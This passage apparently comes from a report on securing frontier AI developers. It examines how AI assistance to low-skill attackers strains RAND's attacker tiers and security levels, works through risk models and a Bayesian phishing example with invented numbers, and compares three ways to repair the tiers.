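| SL3 | 2 | 1% | 36% |
| SL4 | 4 | 0.01% | 13% |
| SL5 | 8 | Almost zero | 1.7% |

The same misjudgement of an attacker's skill is much less dangerous at SL5 than at SL3. Real layers are rarely fully independent, because one flaw or stolen account may get an attacker through several of them. The attacker's actual chances of getting through would therefore probably be higher at every level than if the layers were independent.

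The argument that mistakes mostly cost money is therefore stronger for developers that already have a lot of protection than for those still building it. RAND generally recommends getting one level's safeguards working well before investing in the next, so a company working toward SL3 may spend a long time at SL1 or SL2, where the amateur in the worked example can find attacks that no safeguard covers. RAND also warns that extra spending against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

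Aiming too high can slow a developer's work as well as cost it money. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than lower levels. A developer that believes it must choose between SL2 and SL4 might stay at SL2 because it thinks SL4 would slow its research too much, even though a few more software safeguards would have stopped the attacker it was worried about.

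### Estimating the effect on risk

A developer can also ask how much damage AI adds, rather than which tier an attacker belongs to. The nine risk models by Murray and colleagues keep RAND's tiers as labels but estimate AI's effect separately on four quantities: the number of attackers (N), the attempts each makes per year (A), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the damage from each success (D). If these are treated as fixed numbers, the expected damage per year is N × A × P × D.

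The researchers built each model in several steps:

1. They estimated the four quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using threat intelligence and past cases, and had an expert review the result.
2. They divided the attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and estimated the chance of completing each one.
3. They chose two sets of hacking tasks for AI models, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what AI can do.
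4. They asked experts, or language models playing experts, how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
5. They drew values repeatedly from the ranges the experts gave and combined them into a distribution for the total damage.

The fourth step links risk to test results, so the researchers can use a new AI model's scores to estimate the risk it poses. The table uses invented numbers to show why separate estimates are useful.

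| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $5 million | $15.8 million | 3.2 |

The expected damage more than triples, although none of the four quantities doubles. The other three ratios multiply to about 2, so someone who looked only at the chance of success would estimate about half the actual multiplier.

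Murray and colleagues similarly found that all four quantities contributed to the increase in risk, and that none played the key role across their models. The AI available at the time raised total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Total risk would rise much further if AI could reliably solve every task in the two test sets.

The models showed no consistent link between an attacker's tier and uplift, but this doesn't establish that there is none. The nine human experts estimated only one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts, but differed more on quantities such as the number of attackers, and often predicted less uplift. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. The number of attackers is one of the most important unknowns for the lowest tiers,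 so variation in the estimates could easily hide a real link.

The models are also of limited use for repairing the tiers, because each scenario takes its attacker from an existing tier. They separate AI's effects on risk, but they don't vary an attacker's skill while holding money and access fixed. A developer could learn from such a model that amateur phishing had become more damaging, but not which abilities the amateurs still lacked.

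### A Bayesian network for phishing

An analyst can use a Bayesian network to vary an attacker's attributes one at a time. The network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table with the probability of each value given its direct causes. Jackson and colleagues propose such networks for deciding when an AI model's cyber risk has become unacceptable, with phishing as their example. Murray and colleagues use them to combine their estimates.

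A simplified phishing network might have four variables: whether the attacker is skilled, whether they use AI, whether the email is convincing, and whether the recipient gives up a password. Skill and AI affect the email, and the email affects the recipient. Suppose recipients give up their password 30 percent of the time if the email is convincing and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. All numbers in this example are invented.

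| Attacker | Chance that the email is convincing | Chance of getting a password |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, without AI | 10% | 7.5% |
| Unskilled, with AI | 70% | 22.5% |
| Skilled, without AI | 60% | 20% |
| Skilled, with AI | 80% | 25% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. For an unskilled attacker with AI, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.225. AI triples the unskilled attacker's chance of success but raises the skilled attacker's by only a quarter.

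The network also works backwards, from what a defender sees to the likely attacker. Suppose 20 percent of attackers are skilled. If nobody uses AI, the chance that a convincing email came from a skilled attacker is:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If everyone uses AI, it is:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 22%

A convincing email used to be good evidence of a skilled attacker. With AI it is almost no evidence, because the chance that the sender is skilled stays close to 20 percent, the share of attackers the defender already knew were skilled. For the same reason, defenders can no longer infer an attacker's tier from the quality of the attack.

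Jackson and colleagues value these networks because they can combine different kinds of evidence, show uncertainty and take in new results. For example, if a trial found that unskilled people with AI wrote convincing emails only 40 percent of the time, an analyst would change one entry in the table and leave the rest of the network as it was. The chance of getting a password would then fall from 22.5 to 15 percent.

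The tables can become very large, however, because a variable with k yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ rows. If the success of an attack depended directly on all five attributes, and each had three possible values, the table would need 3⁵ = 243 rows. Intermediate variables, like the email in this example, reduce the number of rows because each depends on only a few causes.

The example also assumes that skilled and unskilled attackers are equally likely to use AI, because its diagram has no arrow between skill and AI. If that were false, comparing attackers with and without AI in a mixed population would give misleading results, and the neat diagram might make the mistake harder to notice.

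### Danger thresholds that name skill

Some developers already consider skill separately when they judge how dangerous a model is. When Jackson and colleagues compared company frameworks in January 2026, Amazon's critical threshold covered helping a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Microsoft's high-risk threshold covered helping a "low- to medium-skilled actor" carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks.

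These passages describe the attacker by skill and don't mention budget, deadline or access to the target. Other companies used different tests. OpenAI's "High" threshold was the removal of bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, and Google DeepMind's was enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. These thresholds may have changed, since companies revise such documents often (Anthropic's policy has gone from version 2.2 in the comparison to 3.4).

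A company can contradict itself if its danger thresholds mention attackers' skill but its security planning relies on attacker tiers. Suppose it concludes that a new model would let a moderately skilled person find valuable zero-days. RAND's 2024 table gives OC2, a single broadly capable hacker, a score of only 2 for that attack. Once such people can use the model, or a similar one from another company, that score is too low. The danger assessment already contains the information needed to correct the score, but the company's security planners would have to use it.

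The thresholds have the opposite weakness to the tiers. They cover only skill, so they could make a model look equally dangerous whether or not the person it helps could afford the attack or get near the target.

### Three repairs compared

The smallest repair is to update the scores periodically. A larger one is to keep the tiers but rate skill separately. The most thorough is to replace the tiers with capability profiles, which rate each of an attacker's attributes separately.

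| Repair | What it costs | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the scores at intervals | Expert estimates for up to 190 scores each time | Scores that AI has made too low | Attackers who are uneven in different ways |
| Add a skill rating | A decision about how far each of the 38 vectors depends on skill | Amateurs with professional technical skill | Uneven access, money or patience |
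| Use capability profiles | Many more estimates, and the loss of a common scale | Any uneven attacker that someone thinks to include | Disagreement about which attackers to include |

Updating the scores would take fewer than the maximum of 190 estimates. AI has mainly improved technical skill, so the update could focus on the 15 of the 38 vectors that belong to RAND's four groups of ordinary hacking attacks. Updating those for the lowest three tiers would take 45 estimates. RAND's experts also disagreed relatively little about digital attacks and about less capable attackers, so a panel might agree fairly quickly. But the new scores would soon be out of date. At AISI's estimated rate, the length of task that AI can complete would grow nearly sixfold between annual updates.

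An update would also make the two lowest tiers harder to tell apart. If the AI-assisted amateur's scores from the worked example replaced OC1's, OC2 would have to score at least as high, because the tiers are cumulative. OC1 and OC2 would then be identical on the example's seven vectors. The new scores would describe the amateur accurately, but developers would no longer have much reason to distinguish SL1 from SL2 on those vectors.

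A skill rating avoids this by leaving the tiers unchanged. A label such as "OC1, skill 3" could mean an amateur's resources with the technical skill of OC3. The developer would use OC3's score for vectors that depend on skill and OC1's score for those that depend on money or contacts. If a vector needed both, the developer would use the lower score, because having one doesn't make up for lacking the other.

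This method gives the amateur's scores on the seven vectors in the worked example without new estimates. The developer would then need SL1 plus three software safeguards, which should cost much less than SL3. The result would probably be too cautious, because OC3's technical scores also reflect the time and staff of a criminal group. People would still disagree about vectors that depend partly on skill.

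A skill rating doesn't help much with an employee who uses an AI agent, because OC3 already combines insiders with criminal groups. RAND could split OC3 in two and give insiders their own skill rating. That would be a fairly small change to the definitions, but developers would have to work out which of SL3's safeguards apply to each half.

Capability profiles could describe all of these attackers, but scoring every combination would be impractical. Five attributes with three values each give 243 profiles, and rating each against 38 vectors would take 9,234 estimates. A developer could instead choose a few profiles, such as an AI-assisted amateur, an employee with an agent, a rich criminal gang and an intelligence agency, and adopt every safeguard that any of them requires. RAND did this on a small scale with SL3, which covers both insiders and criminal groups.

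The more serious drawback of profiles is that developers would no longer share a scale. RAND says that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels so that each organisation can define its own needs. It warns that, without some other calibration, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. A regulator would have to compare companies' lists of attackers before comparing their safeguards, and a company could save money by leaving out an attacker that was expensive to stop.

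A skill rating is probably the best of the three for now. It addresses the change with the strongest evidence, and developers can keep their existing levels. It would still need updated scores, since its numbers come from RAND's table. Profiles are more useful inside a company, where security staff can match them to particular systems and don't need to compare their results with anyone else's. If AI starts to supply access or patience as readily as skill, one extra rating won't be enough, and the case for using profiles more widely will be much stronger.
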